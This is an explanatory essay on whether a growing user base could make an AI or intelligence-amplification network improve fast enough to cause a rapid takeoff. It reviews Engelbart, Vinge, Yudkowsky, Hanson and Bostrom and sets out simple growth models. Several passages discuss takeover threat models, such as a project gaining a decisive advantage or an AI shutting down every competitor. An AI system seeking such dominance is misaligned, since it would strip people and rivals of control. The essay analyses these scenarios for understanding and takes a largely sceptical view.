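# Can More Users Make a System Smarter Fast Enough to Cause an AI Takeoff?

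## The argument and the ideas it needs

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff lasts months or a few years at most. The best-known way one could happen is through AI systems that do AI research. They help build better systems, which then do the research better, and this process can continue without new users. Growth in the number of users could also cause a rapid takeoff. If a system makes its users better at solving problems, more people will want it, and they bring computers, data, money and ideas that can improve it further.

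In steps, the argument for a takeoff driven by users goes as follows.

1. A system makes its users more capable.
2. New users, and new subsystems that people attach to the system, add computers, data, money or ideas.
3. These additions raise the system's performance and make it more useful.
4. A better system attracts more users.
5. Each pass through the loop is at least as productive as the last, so growth compounds into a takeoff.

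The chain of argument is a reconstruction that combines links from different sources. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) came closest to the whole chain, proposing an open-source AI industry whose users would supply ideas, labour and computing power. Clemmensen's *Paths to the Singularity* (1996) described people and computers improving their own tools together until progress becomes "hyper-exponential", but this required only a computer system and one or more humans, not a growing crowd. *How I learned to stop worrying and love the imminent internet singularity* starts from amateurs with ever more powerful tools and adds that many small participants can together outweigh the large ones. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a financial loop in which revenue from AI pays for chips, the chips make the AI better, and better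 AI earns more revenue.

### The terms

Intelligence amplification (IA) means using tools to make people better at solving problems, as opposed to building a machine that works alone. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart wrote of "augmenting man's intellect" in much the same sense in the early 1960s. Nielsen (2015), in slides on Engelbart's work, gave the example that most people can multiply 427 by 784 with pencil and paper but not in their heads. The brain is the same in both cases, but the person can do more with the tool, and step 1 is about this joint ability of person and tool.

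An IA network is a set of people, computers and programs linked so that each can use the abilities of the others. Drivers who use a navigation app are part of one. Their phones report how fast traffic is moving, a program combines the reports into a map of delays, and each driver can then pick a better route than they would have found alone. Someone doing sums on paper is not part of an IA network, because nobody else gains from the sums.

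A subsystem is a part added to the network to do a task of its own. It may be a tool, a model or an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision). In the navigation app, a feature that finds free parking spaces would be a subsystem. Subsystems can add abilities without adding people, so the argument allows a version of the loop in which most additions to the network are programs.

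Compute is the amount of calculation available for training AI systems (adjusting them on data until they perform well) or for running them afterwards. Because it is a total, a thousand slow machines may provide as much compute as ten fast ones, but whether they are as useful depends on how well the work can be divided among them.

In a feedback loop, the result of a process becomes an input to the same process. In a savings account, for example, interest is added to the balance, so the next year's interest is larger. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the AI version in two stages: AI does work to improve AI, and after a time lag, the AI is better. The loop's generation time is the time one full pass takes. Forethought put the main lag at about three months if the work consists of training a new leading model, and at years if it includes building chip factories.

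Loops that run through users have a different kind of delay, because people have to hear of a product, learn to use it and rearrange their work around it. *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* is a 1998 collection of replies to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had forecast superhuman machines within decades. One contributor observed that businesses had used computers widely for decades, but productivity gains had become visible only in the previous few years, as companies reorganised their processes.

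### How users could improve the system

Users can act on the system by five routes, and a single person may take several of them at once.

- **Attracting others:** a user recommends the system, or makes it more valuable to colleagues simply by being on it.
- **Supplying data:** queries, corrections and ratings give developers material from which to improve the system.
- **Lending machines:** idle processors in homes and offices take on part of the calculation.
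- **Sharing and paying for data centres:** fees from many users buy computers that hardly any of them could afford or keep busy alone.
- **Adding subsystems:** a user with an idea builds a tool, a model or an agent that the others can then use.

The five ways users can improve the system need not weaken at the same rate as the network grows. The millionth user's data may largely repeat what the first thousand supplied, but the millionth computer calculates as fast as the first. A new tool may help everybody or only the person who made it. "More users make the system better" therefore covers several claims, and one can be true while another is false.

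### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

If steps 1 to 4 all hold for some product, it may win its market. The growth is then in the number of users, which has a limit. *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* describes adoption as usually following an S-shaped curve, with slow growth among enthusiasts and the rich, then a steep climb, then a levelling off once a large fraction of people have the product. Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when few people owned one. By the time of the collection, a sizeable percentage of the population did, and the phone had lost its social meaning. 80,000 Hours makes the same point with electric lights, which changed daily life but did not lead people to buy ever more of them in a self-sustaining loop. A service with a billion users can double only about three times before it reaches everyone on Earth.

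By contrast, an industry that grows exponentially doubles its output at regular intervals for as long as the trend holds. 80,000 Hours reports a calculation by the research group Epoch AI that uses a standard model of economic growth. In that model, if a general-purpose robot cost less than $10,000, total output would grow by 30% a year, because robots could build more robots, and doubling both workers and tools roughly doubles output. That growth would be extraordinary by present standards, but output would still take about two and a half years to double in the second decade, as it did in the first.

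Growth is faster than exponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. According to 80,000 Hours, this begins in the robot economy once the robots also contribute to innovation, so that each worker becomes more productive as the number of workers rises. The difference from exponential growth is small at first but becomes very large. A system whose capability doubles every twelve months takes ten years to become about a thousand times as capable. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the system gets there in under four years.

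However, the shape of a growth curve does not determine how long a takeoff lasts. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world economy hardly grew before agriculture, grew by perhaps 0.1% a year after it, and grew by more than 1% a year during the industrial revolution. This acceleration took thousands of years. Exponential growth, which has a constant rate, would still feel explosive if the doubling time were one month. A forecast of rapid takeoff therefore needs a reason for the speed of growth as well as for the shape of the curve.

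It also has to concern capability rather than user numbers or revenue. The three often rise together, but a company can triple its users with a product that is no better than last year's, and an industry can double its output by making twice as many copies of the same machine. Figures for users and revenue are much easier to find than figures for capability, so it is tempting to use them instead.

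### Fast growth and sudden jumps

A takeoff can be rapid without any single leap. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as broadly able as a person.) The size of a discontinuity is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, AI Impacts found a discontinuity of a bit over five years in the ratings of chess programs in 2007. Discontinuities of more than about ten years appear to be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts had verified around five when it wrote, but had not finished searching.

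By this definition, a feedback loop does not strictly produce a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last. A monthly plot of the second system in the example above would curve upwards without a break. AI Impacts grants that a fast enough loop would look much like a jump to the people affected. LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about takeoff has taken place, distinguishes a "hard" takeoff from a "soft" one purely by speed.

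Quick distribution is not a discontinuity either, though it can resemble one. A developer can send a new version of a program to a vast number of machines in a day. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which spreads easily but on each machine replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying multiplies a jump that has already happened somewhere else, but it is hard to see how copying could create one.

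In a mailing-list post, Clemmensen (1998) compared the singularity to a supercooled liquid that freezes completely when a seed crystal drops into it. The liquid stood for the computing power already available on the internet, and the crystal for software that nobody had yet written. A sudden jump of this kind depends on a large stock of unused capacity. A loop that has to gain capacity one user at a time looks more likely to produce a steepening curve. The difference matters because some of the dangers people associate with takeoff, such as one party gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, arguably require a large discontinuity.

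### Why step 5 does not follow from the others

Steps 1 to 4 establish that there is a loop and that each pass through it improves the system, but not by how much. For example, a system's score on some test of ability could rise by 100 points on the first pass, 50 on the second, 25 on the third, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every improvement would bring in a few more users, so the first four steps would always hold, but the total gain would never exceed 200 points.

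If each pass adds a steady 100 points, growth is linear. For growth to compound, the gains have to increase in proportion to the system's size, say 10% each time, and the passes must not slow down. Growth is then exponential, but whether it is a rapid takeoff depends on the generation time. At 10% per pass, a system with one pass a year takes more than seven years to double, while a system with one pass a week takes less than two months.

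There are good reasons to expect the gains to shrink. The economist Robin Hanson, in his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, pointed out that people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. He noted that computers had for decades made engineers in effect much smarter without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip, because the design tasks grew harder at the same time. He also distinguished a higher level of output from a higher rate of growth. A tool that speeds up certain calculations makes some kinds of production cheaper and so raises output once, but it gives no reason to expect faster growth every year afterwards.

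Chips can also be evidence for the other side. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. Returns that large are far from exhausted. But most of the gain went to whoever bought the chips, and only a modest part came back as money for designing the next ones. This helps explain why progress stayed steady despite such high returns.

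A loop that runs through users could lose gains in the same way. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast with the help of an AI system has become more capable, as step 1 requires. She will probably spend the time she saves on more contracts or at home. The system gets her subscription fee and a record of her corrections, and neither is likely to double just because she drafts twice as fast. Step 5 holds only if enough of what users gain returns to the system, and the system can turn it into improvements that do not get steadily harder to make.

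Writers on both sides of the wider dispute about self-improving AI see the same difficulty. Yudkowsky, who takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, says the key issue is the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much putting intellectual work back into building a mind or machine improves it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the case for AI agents quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions without enough support. AI Impacts puts the burden of proof on those who expect the loop to run away, since positive feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough and for long enough to dominate anything. It says the argument would be strong if there were a reason to expect one particular loop to be unusually fast and persistent, and if measured relationships between its parts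 implied very fast growth.

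## Early versions of the argument and the dispute over them

### Engelbart's bootstrapping

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, of the Stanford Research Institute in California, proposed to make people better at solving problems by redesigning all the aids they think with. His report *Augmenting Human Intellect* divided these aids into four kinds: artefacts (physical tools, including tools for handling symbols), language, methods, and training in the use of the other three. Engelbart treated a person and these aids as one system, and thought engineers could redesign its changeable parts as they would those of any other system. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, he chose this goal because helping teams in general work better would benefit every team with an important problem to solve.

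Engelbart expected one improvement to lead to others. He imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that copied any line the writer swept it across. This would make it quick to rearrange old drafts, so a writer could begin by putting ideas down loosely and sort them out later. Easier revision would also let the writer keep more elaborate working files, and use those files to manage more complicated procedures. Engelbart thought this small device could lead a person to reorganise much of the rest of their work.

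Engelbart thought that if the matter were left to the market, equipment would arrive slowly and people would change their habits a little at a time, until the accumulated changes created demand for something more radical. A research programme could speed this up by demonstrating better ways of working, because competitive people would then want the equipment. This argument already contains much of steps 1 to 4, since tools make users more capable and users create demand for better tools. However, Engelbart claimed only that the guided process would be "considerably more rapid" than the ordinary one, without estimating how much, and his argument does not require each round to yield as much as the last.

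The staff of Engelbart's laboratory used their experimental system for their own work, including writing reports about it for their funders, and this gave them a better tool for building the next version. Engelbart called this bootstrapping.

He later extended the scheme to whole organisations. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* calls an organisation's main work, such as making mousetraps or writing laws, its A activity. The B activity improves how the organisation does A, for example with new tools. The C activity improves B by looking for better ways to find problems, try out remedies and spread the lessons. Most organisations do some of all three but tend to neglect C.

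An organisation may want to keep A and B to itself, but C is much the same everywhere, so organisations can share the work and the cost. Engelbart used the term "networked improvement community" for a group that exists to improve something and also uses advanced tools to improve how its own members work together. An association for digital libraries, for instance, would keep an exemplary digital library of its members' writings. Several such communities could send representatives to a further community, which would try out the best practices from all of them and report back the results. The Doug Engelbart Institute expects this to produce a "compounding return on investment", with members pulling further and further ahead of non-members.

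This is a nearly complete IA network, and "compounding" is in effect step 5. The support for it is thin, consisting mainly of a comparison between two imaginary organisations, one of which has an active C team and keeps getting faster at improving. The comparison describes compounding but doesn't show that it happens.

### Vinge's waking networks

Engelbart wanted to make people and organisations more effective, while Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, thought the same kind of network might produce something superhuman. He listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: superhuman computers, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He grouped networks and interfaces together as intelligence amplification, which he thought would probably be a much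 easier route than AI. The hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so building on a working mind should be easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one.

His best example of a network at work was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He believed that the computer systems of the time would have broken down under their own complexity if administrators had not helped one another there. He also thought that the internet was advancing faster than any other IA project on his list and might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

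Usenet is good evidence for the limited claim that people who pool what they know can maintain machines that none of them could maintain alone. But better maintenance does not compound by itself, and Vinge did not explain how a network would go from providing useful advice to "waking up."

He described how his forecast could fail. If the brain does far more computation than most people estimated, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further progress. The world would then have very powerful machines but no runaway. Whether people could automate design work became central to the debate fifteen years later.

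### The Plan to Singularity

In 1999 and 2000 Yudkowsky set out a schedule for the fast takeoff he hoped for. His goal was a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the abilities it gained each time. He wanted it by 2010 and preferably by 2005, because he feared that weapons made with nanotechnology (machinery built on the scale of atoms) would otherwise come first. He thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to write, so he planned to spread most of the work across the world.

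Volunteers would develop the core of the system as open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. Every brilliant idea in a closed project uses up money and staff, but he argued that a brilliant enough idea in an open project attracts more programmers, who bring labour and further ideas.

Enthusiasm alone might not attract enough people, so the plan also called for an industry. The first product would be an AI that helped programmers write and debug software. Yudkowsky put information technology at half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies would have good reason to adopt a tool that cut development costs. They would then write modules for particular subjects, such as cash-flow analysis, and plug them into the shared core. These modules are subsystems in the sense used here. Once the AI could learn, each additional user would also add computing power to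 work on improvements that others could copy.

For this last purpose he imagined a "Planetary AI Pool". A word processor that had found a useful trick would upload it, and other people's word processors would download it and try it. Yudkowsky thought the pool would apply an enormous amount of computing power to small changes in code, but with no more intelligence than the best single machine in it. He also worried that the pool would find all the easy improvements in its first two days, after which nothing interesting would happen and users would have no reason to stay. The loop would then work, but stop almost immediately.

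A research team, not the crowd, was to finish the best version of the system and run it, on a rented supercomputer if the institute's own machines were too weak. In earlier drafts, the final program would have run over the internet on many people's computers. Yudkowsky dropped that idea and gave the risk of public or government opposition as a primary reason. Such a program would have needed a great deal of publicity and would have been a tempting target for regulation. He also thought it created too many opportunities for things to go wrong. These political and practical reasons leave open whether such a network could have done the computation.

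Yudkowsky soon gave up most of the rest of the plan. According to a notice at the top of it, much of the plan became obsolete after July 2000, when the Singularity Institute was founded to pursue the project. The institute no longer intended to use an open-source method, an AI industry might be unnecessary, and a private team would build the seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky had come to believe that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had thought, and he kept the old plan as a fallback in case it took more. He gave up on a growing crowd of users because he thought he could probably do without it, not because he had found that it would fail to improve the system. Even in the original plan, the users' job was to prepare the materials for an AI that would then improve itself.

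### Hanson's UberTool

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improving systems in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. They often used the word "foom" for a system that improves its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps the main improvements for its own developers, who use them to make still better tools. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

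His case against such plans has five premises.

1. Tools help people to make other tools, and the help can run in a circle, with A improving B, B improving C, and C improving A.
2. A set of tools can improve very quickly when the circle is short and the help is strong, but such bursts usually run out. By Hanson's count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.
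3. Computers were unusually well suited to a burst of this kind, and Engelbart understood this before almost anyone else. He led a skilled team for years. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext (documents joined by links).
4. Engelbart's team still displaced hardly anything. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its tools.
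5. A small team of AI minds that improves itself and takes over the world is a similar scenario, so anyone who finds it plausible should explain why UberTool is not.

Hanson did not think that Engelbart had missed some vital idea. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually build up in a large community of builders and users.

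This explanation partly supports the user-driven argument. If tools improve through thousands of small contributions, a system with many users has an advantage over an isolated team, much as steps 2 and 3 suppose. But the contributions then arrive only as fast as a community works things out, and Hanson gave no reason to think this pace would keep rising.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky did not dispute what had happened to Engelbart's team, but he denied that a tool that helps people think was a good model for a thinking machine. He wrote that a computer might make people 10% better at various problems, but "the mouse doesn't run off and write better mice", so people still had to do most of the work of advancing computer technology. He added that there might have been "a situation on our hands" if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

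Hanson found the figure of 10% implausible. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with 1950 equipment, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky conceded that the gain was much larger in many tasks, but he cared about the part of the gain that goes into better tools, which people can then use to make still better ones.

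He illustrated the difference with an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster without changing what they do. Suppose the compiler is run on itself and becomes 20% faster. It can now search for more improvements in the same time, so a second run brings the total gain to 24%, and a third brings it to 24.8%. Each extra gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total never passes 25%. The loop gain, k, is the further improvement that each unit of improvement produces, and here it is 0.2. When k stays below 1, the gains keep shrinking and the total levels off.

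Yudkowsky thought that k was low for Engelbart's tools because people don't see most of the work their minds do. Writers notice themselves struggling with a typewriter, but not how their brains come up with a good sentence or argument. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the intellectual labour of writing went into struggling with the typewriter, Yudkowsky wrote, then a word processor he expected to make writers 20% better would make them only 2% better. The same would hold for inventing new software if most of the invention happens "in the shower" and the computer only helps people type up the result.

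Engelbart also could not make his users as capable as he was. He had designed his system for someone who would train carefully and use it as intelligently as he did, and such people are rare. Yudkowsky's example of what ordinary organisations do with good tools was the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista. Forty-three people had a say in it, the debate lasted more than a year, and the result was an unimpressive menu with a couple of hundred lines of code. The example illustrates how more contributors can make agreement harder as well as add ideas, though one bad menu does not prove much about large groups.

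He then applied the same reasoning to a company like UberTool. Its tools might make the staff 50% more productive, the extra productivity might lead to tools worth another 10%, and those might lead to a further 1%. Together, the three gains raise output by about 67% (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67), and then the process practically stops. If the outside world has a thousand times as many brains, the company is still tiny in comparison.

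The company also depends on the outside world for most of what it uses. It buys its chips and electricity from suppliers, and it cannot use its private tools to speed up their research. If it makes only 1% of the progress that it relies on, a 50% improvement in its own work raises its overall rate of progress by 0.5% (0.01 × 50%). Yudkowsky thought this advantage would be too small to notice, since companies and universities routinely create obstacles that waste more than 10% of their own scientists' potential.

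In his view, Engelbart had succeeded in one sense, because computer mice came into use around the world. But they spread in a "broad slow cascade" that merged into ordinary economic growth.

### How far the reply applies to user networks

The 1% calculation is an argument against a small, secretive team, but it applies less to a larger network. A network that includes most of the world's programmers, chip designers and scientists produces most of the progress it uses. If it produced 80% of that progress, a tool that made its members 50% more productive would speed up its progress by 40%. Engelbart's later communities, which were meant to share what they learned, would have had an advantage over UberTool in this respect.

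The argument about hidden work applies to a network of any size. If a tool makes each user 2% better at inventing tools, a million users with the tool are only 2% better at inventing them than the same million without it. Each new user also adds an ordinary brain that can have ideas, but that gain ends when there is nobody left to recruit. The network could therefore grow and improve for a long time even if later passes through the loop were less productive than earlier ones.

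Yudkowsky exempted systems that do the thinking themselves. If UberTool were a mind, and its improvements could automate more and more of the outside world's intellectual labour, "then it would be a different story". An improvement would then help with inventing ideas as well as typing, and the system could repeat it at the next level. The exemption depends on what the system can do, regardless of whether it has users. The 2008 examples were mice and word processors, but an IA network with subsystems that design experiments or invent algorithms would fall at least partly under the exemption.

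Hanson was not convinced that thinking deserved this special place. He pointed out that many innovations let people deliberately change something they previously could not, and that each one adds ways to improve everything else. He granted that growth rates had very rarely changed, but asked why only changes to "our mental architecture" should count as recursive. Yudkowsky pictured a tree of causes. Evolution, which shaped the brain, is at the root. The brain's own processes are above it, followed by skills such as scientific method, then particular knowledge, and finally particular problems such as building a bridge. A change near the root affects everything above it, and in his view people had never been able to change the brain level. The two could agree about Engelbart and still disagree about AI, because history contains no example of the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

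The closest thing to a test was Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used rules of thumb and could revise them, including its rules for revising rules. It won a championship in the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements did not lead to enough new ones, and its progress stalled even though Lenat helped prune its rules. Yudkowsky argued that this happened because Eurisko lacked insight and searched almost blindly. That may be right, and it would mean that automating the loop leads to runaway improvement only when the automated thinker is good enough at finding improvements to keep k above 1.

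### Tyler's claim that the explosion has begun

Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, argues instead that Hanson and Yudkowsky drew the boundary of the system in the wrong place. He says an intelligence explosion needs only an intelligent system that can modify itself, and that human civilisation together with its machines is already such a system. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and programs do much of a programmer's old work, such as managing memory, detecting errors and rearranging code to make it easier to change. Tyler rejects the objection that individual people are not getting smarter, because networks of people and machines do the designing, and those networks are improving.

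Tyler expects no sudden acceleration when people finally leave the loop, because machines will already be writing most of the code by then. People will leave gradually, reviewing the machines' work less and less often as their confidence grows.

Yudkowsky answered this line of thought in a comment on his Engelbart post. He agreed that humanity was in a "foom" compared with the rest of the biosphere, but he was concerned with whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could do the same to human society. He suggested keeping the word "foom" for things that go very fast relative to the person using it.

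This is partly a dispute about a word. Tyler is right that the whole network designs new machines, and Yudkowsky's calculation about a team that makes 1% of its own progress doesn't count against a system that includes everybody. But the explosion Tyler describes is very long. He traces it back through human ancestors to the first animal brains, and quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that the largest nervous systems doubled in size about every fifteen million years, while the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. The acceleration between those two eras is enormous, but a process that takes decades or longer is not a rapid takeoff as defined here. A rapid takeoff would require the network to speed up sharply within a few years, and a gradual handover from people to machines gives no particular reason to expect that.

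### Bostrom's collective superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted improved networks and organisations among the paths to superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to his third chapter, the result might be a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds that interact. People can improve it by adding more minds or organising them better. Bostrom distinguished it from a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster, and from a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice.

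A collective does best at tasks that its members can split up and work on at the same time. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, someone who worked ten times as fast would take a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search, and they would also need time to talk to each other. A group's advantage is that its members may know different things and approach a problem in different ways.

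Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. On this view, a large and well-organised network might never wake up as a single superhuman mind, but it could still do the research that produced one. Its users would then matter mainly because they affected how soon that AI arrived, as in *The Plan to Singularity*.

Members of the reading group disagreed about why larger groups do not achieve proportionally more. One had counted scientific and technological advances in four published lists and concluded that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably risen by about as much, so the total number of advances had hardly changed. He attributed the fall to organisation, arguing that the scientific community could not take in, recognise or spread most of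 what its members found. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought that the easy experiments had been done first. His first experiment in the field was simple, his second was substantially more complicated, and his third was far more complicated still.

The count is weak evidence, because people judge what is "significant" against the other work of the period, and any list is likely to include a few highlights from each era. But the two explanations have different consequences for an IA network. If poor organisation is the bottleneck, better tools for finding and sharing results could recover a large amount of progress that is now being lost. If discoveries are getting harder, the tools have to keep improving just to maintain the present rate of progress.

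### Local and distributed explosions

All these disputes leave open where an explosion would take place. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked why the country with the most knowledge does not move further and further ahead, if knowledge helps people to produce more knowledge. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans, however, did leave chimpanzees further and further behind, because the genetic changes that improved human brains could not spread to chimpanzees.

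In his extreme local scenario, a few AI projects keep their research secret, and their systems are so different that they could hardly exchange improvements anyway. One project finds a basic improvement in its algorithms that raises k above 1. Even if its nearest rival is only seven days behind, the leader may become so capable in that week that it can restrict or shut down every competitor.

In the extreme distributed scenario, a great many projects have systems similar enough to trade improvements freely. Most improvements to any one system come from outside it. A project earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it, just as a novelist earns more by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping the only copy. Projects that fall behind can catch up cheaply, and no part of this economy can take off alone.

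A takeoff driven by users seems to belong near the distributed end, because it needs people to contribute and improvements to spread. But it could also be a mixture. If a company sells access to a system but keeps its workings secret, the users are spread around the world while the improvements accumulate in one place. In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between competitors. Information leaks and shared standards narrow it, and he thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had produced less dominant winners than earlier transitions.

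An intelligence explosion can be fast without being local. Yudkowsky cites a forecast by Hanson in which AI workers gradually take over more of the economy until world output doubles within a month to a year, with no single project in control. That change would be rapid, but machines, rather than people, would be doing the thinking.

Yudkowsky was much less impressed by forecasts of very fast growth in which human brains stay as they are, and described himself as agnostic, leaning towards scepticism. He found it plausible that technology would change about as much between 2000 and 2100 as it had in the previous century if there were no genetic engineering, no people linked through brain–computer interfaces, no superintelligent AI and nothing else that would let minds improve themselves.

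## When a feedback loop becomes explosive

### A single improvement

The loop gain, k, was 0.2 for Yudkowsky's optimising compiler, so each improvement was a fifth the size of the one before. If k is the same on every pass and the first improvement is 1, the next ones are k, k², k³ and so on. When k is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − k), which is twice the first improvement if k is 0.5 and ten times if k is 0.9.

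When k is exactly 1, every pass adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. When k is above 1, each addition is larger than the last.

Just below the threshold, small changes in k have a large effect on the total. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total by about a tenth, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. A small error in estimating k can therefore make a forecast useless when the loop is strong, even if the same error would hardly matter in a weak loop.

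Many real loops are far below the threshold. *Superintelligence 6*, the same reading group's guide to Bostrom's fourth chapter, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement about 0.05% faster. In the time that would have produced another 10%, they get 10.005%. The extra 0.005% is a two-thousandth of the first 10%, so k is about 0.0005.

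### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom described the speed of improvement with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. Progress is twice as fast if effort doubles and difficulty stays the same, but its rate doesn't change if both double.

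Bostrom thought that recalcitrance was high for organisations. People put a vast amount of effort into running them better, yet the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. He thought the internet might be only moderately hard to improve, but that it would probably get harder as people used up the easy improvements. Both judgements make an explosive feedback loop in an IA network seem less likely.

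Bostrom expected progress to speed up at a point he called the crossover, where a system does most of the work of improving itself. An IA network that counts its users as members may be past the crossover from the beginning, because their work is already part of the network's own. But its growth can become explosive only if the effort put into improving it grows faster than the difficulty of doing so. Bostrom's equation is true by definition, so predicting whether this will happen also requires a rule for how effort grows and another for how difficulty changes.

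### A model of users and quality

A small model can supply both rules. Let Q be the quality of the system, U the number of users, and t time. The first equation describes how users respond to quality:

U = aQ^α

Here a is the number of users when quality equals 1, and α (alpha) measures how strongly people respond to improvement. If α is 2, doubling the quality quadruples the number of users.

The second equation describes how quickly the system improves:

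dQ/dt = cU^β Q^φ

The left-hand side is the speed at which quality rises. The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent β (beta) measures how much more users help. If β is 0.3, doubling the number of users makes improvement only 23% faster, perhaps because many of them send the same data or suggest the same ideas.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how the speed of improvement depends on the quality already reached, with the number of users held constant. It combines two opposing effects. A better system is a better tool for making improvements, but its developers have already made the easy ones. If φ is 1, these effects balance so that a constant number of users improves the system by the same percentage each year. If φ is 0.6, the yearly percentage falls by about a quarter each time quality doubles. In Bostrom's terms, cU^β is the effort, and Q^φ is one divided by the difficulty.

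Substituting the first equation into the second removes U:

dQ/dt = ca^β Q^(αβ + φ)

The growth exponent is therefore p = αβ + φ, and ca^β is a combined rate constant. α and β multiply because the user loop has two links, from quality to users and from users back to quality. Quality also affects its own improvement through a separate loop, which adds φ.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same rule to AI research. They use elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They multiply the elasticities along each loop, add the products, and compare the total with 1. Several weak loops can therefore cross this threshold together even if none could alone. The rule is more complicated when chips or data accumulate over the years, because each stock has its own equation,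 but the principle is the same.

There are three cases.

- **p below 1:** quality keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 0.5, for example, quality grows roughly with the square of time.
- **p equal to 1:** every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.
- **p above 1:** each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the equation quality becomes infinite at a finite date.

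Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the previous one, regardless of the pace constant c. If a company spends enough to make c ten times as large, everything happens ten times as fast, but when p is below 1, each doubling still takes longer than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. More spending or effort can produce rapid progress without making a system self-amplifying, and a self-amplifying system may at first look like one that is merely improving steadily.

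### What the infinite value means

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the third kind to two thousand years of world population data. According to Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, they noted that the population was still finite. The curve fitted the past data but could not have stayed accurate until that date.

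Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some factor that the equation leaves out must become dominant by the date when its solution becomes infinite. The equation can still be useful before then, and because growth is so fast near that date, even a short useful period may cover a very large range of capability.

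### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let α = 2, β = 0.3 and φ = 0.6, so that p = 2 × 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.2. Quality starts at 1, and the combined rate constant is also 1. Because p is above 1, quality becomes infinite after 1/(p − 1) = 5 units of time.

Now suppose the number of users can grow only 16-fold. A service with 500 million users could grow about this much before it reached everyone on Earth. Because users grow with the square of quality, they reach the limit when quality is 4, after two doublings. From then on U is constant, so the growth exponent drops from 1.2 to 0.6.

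| Rise in quality | Time with unlimited users | Time with a 16-fold limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
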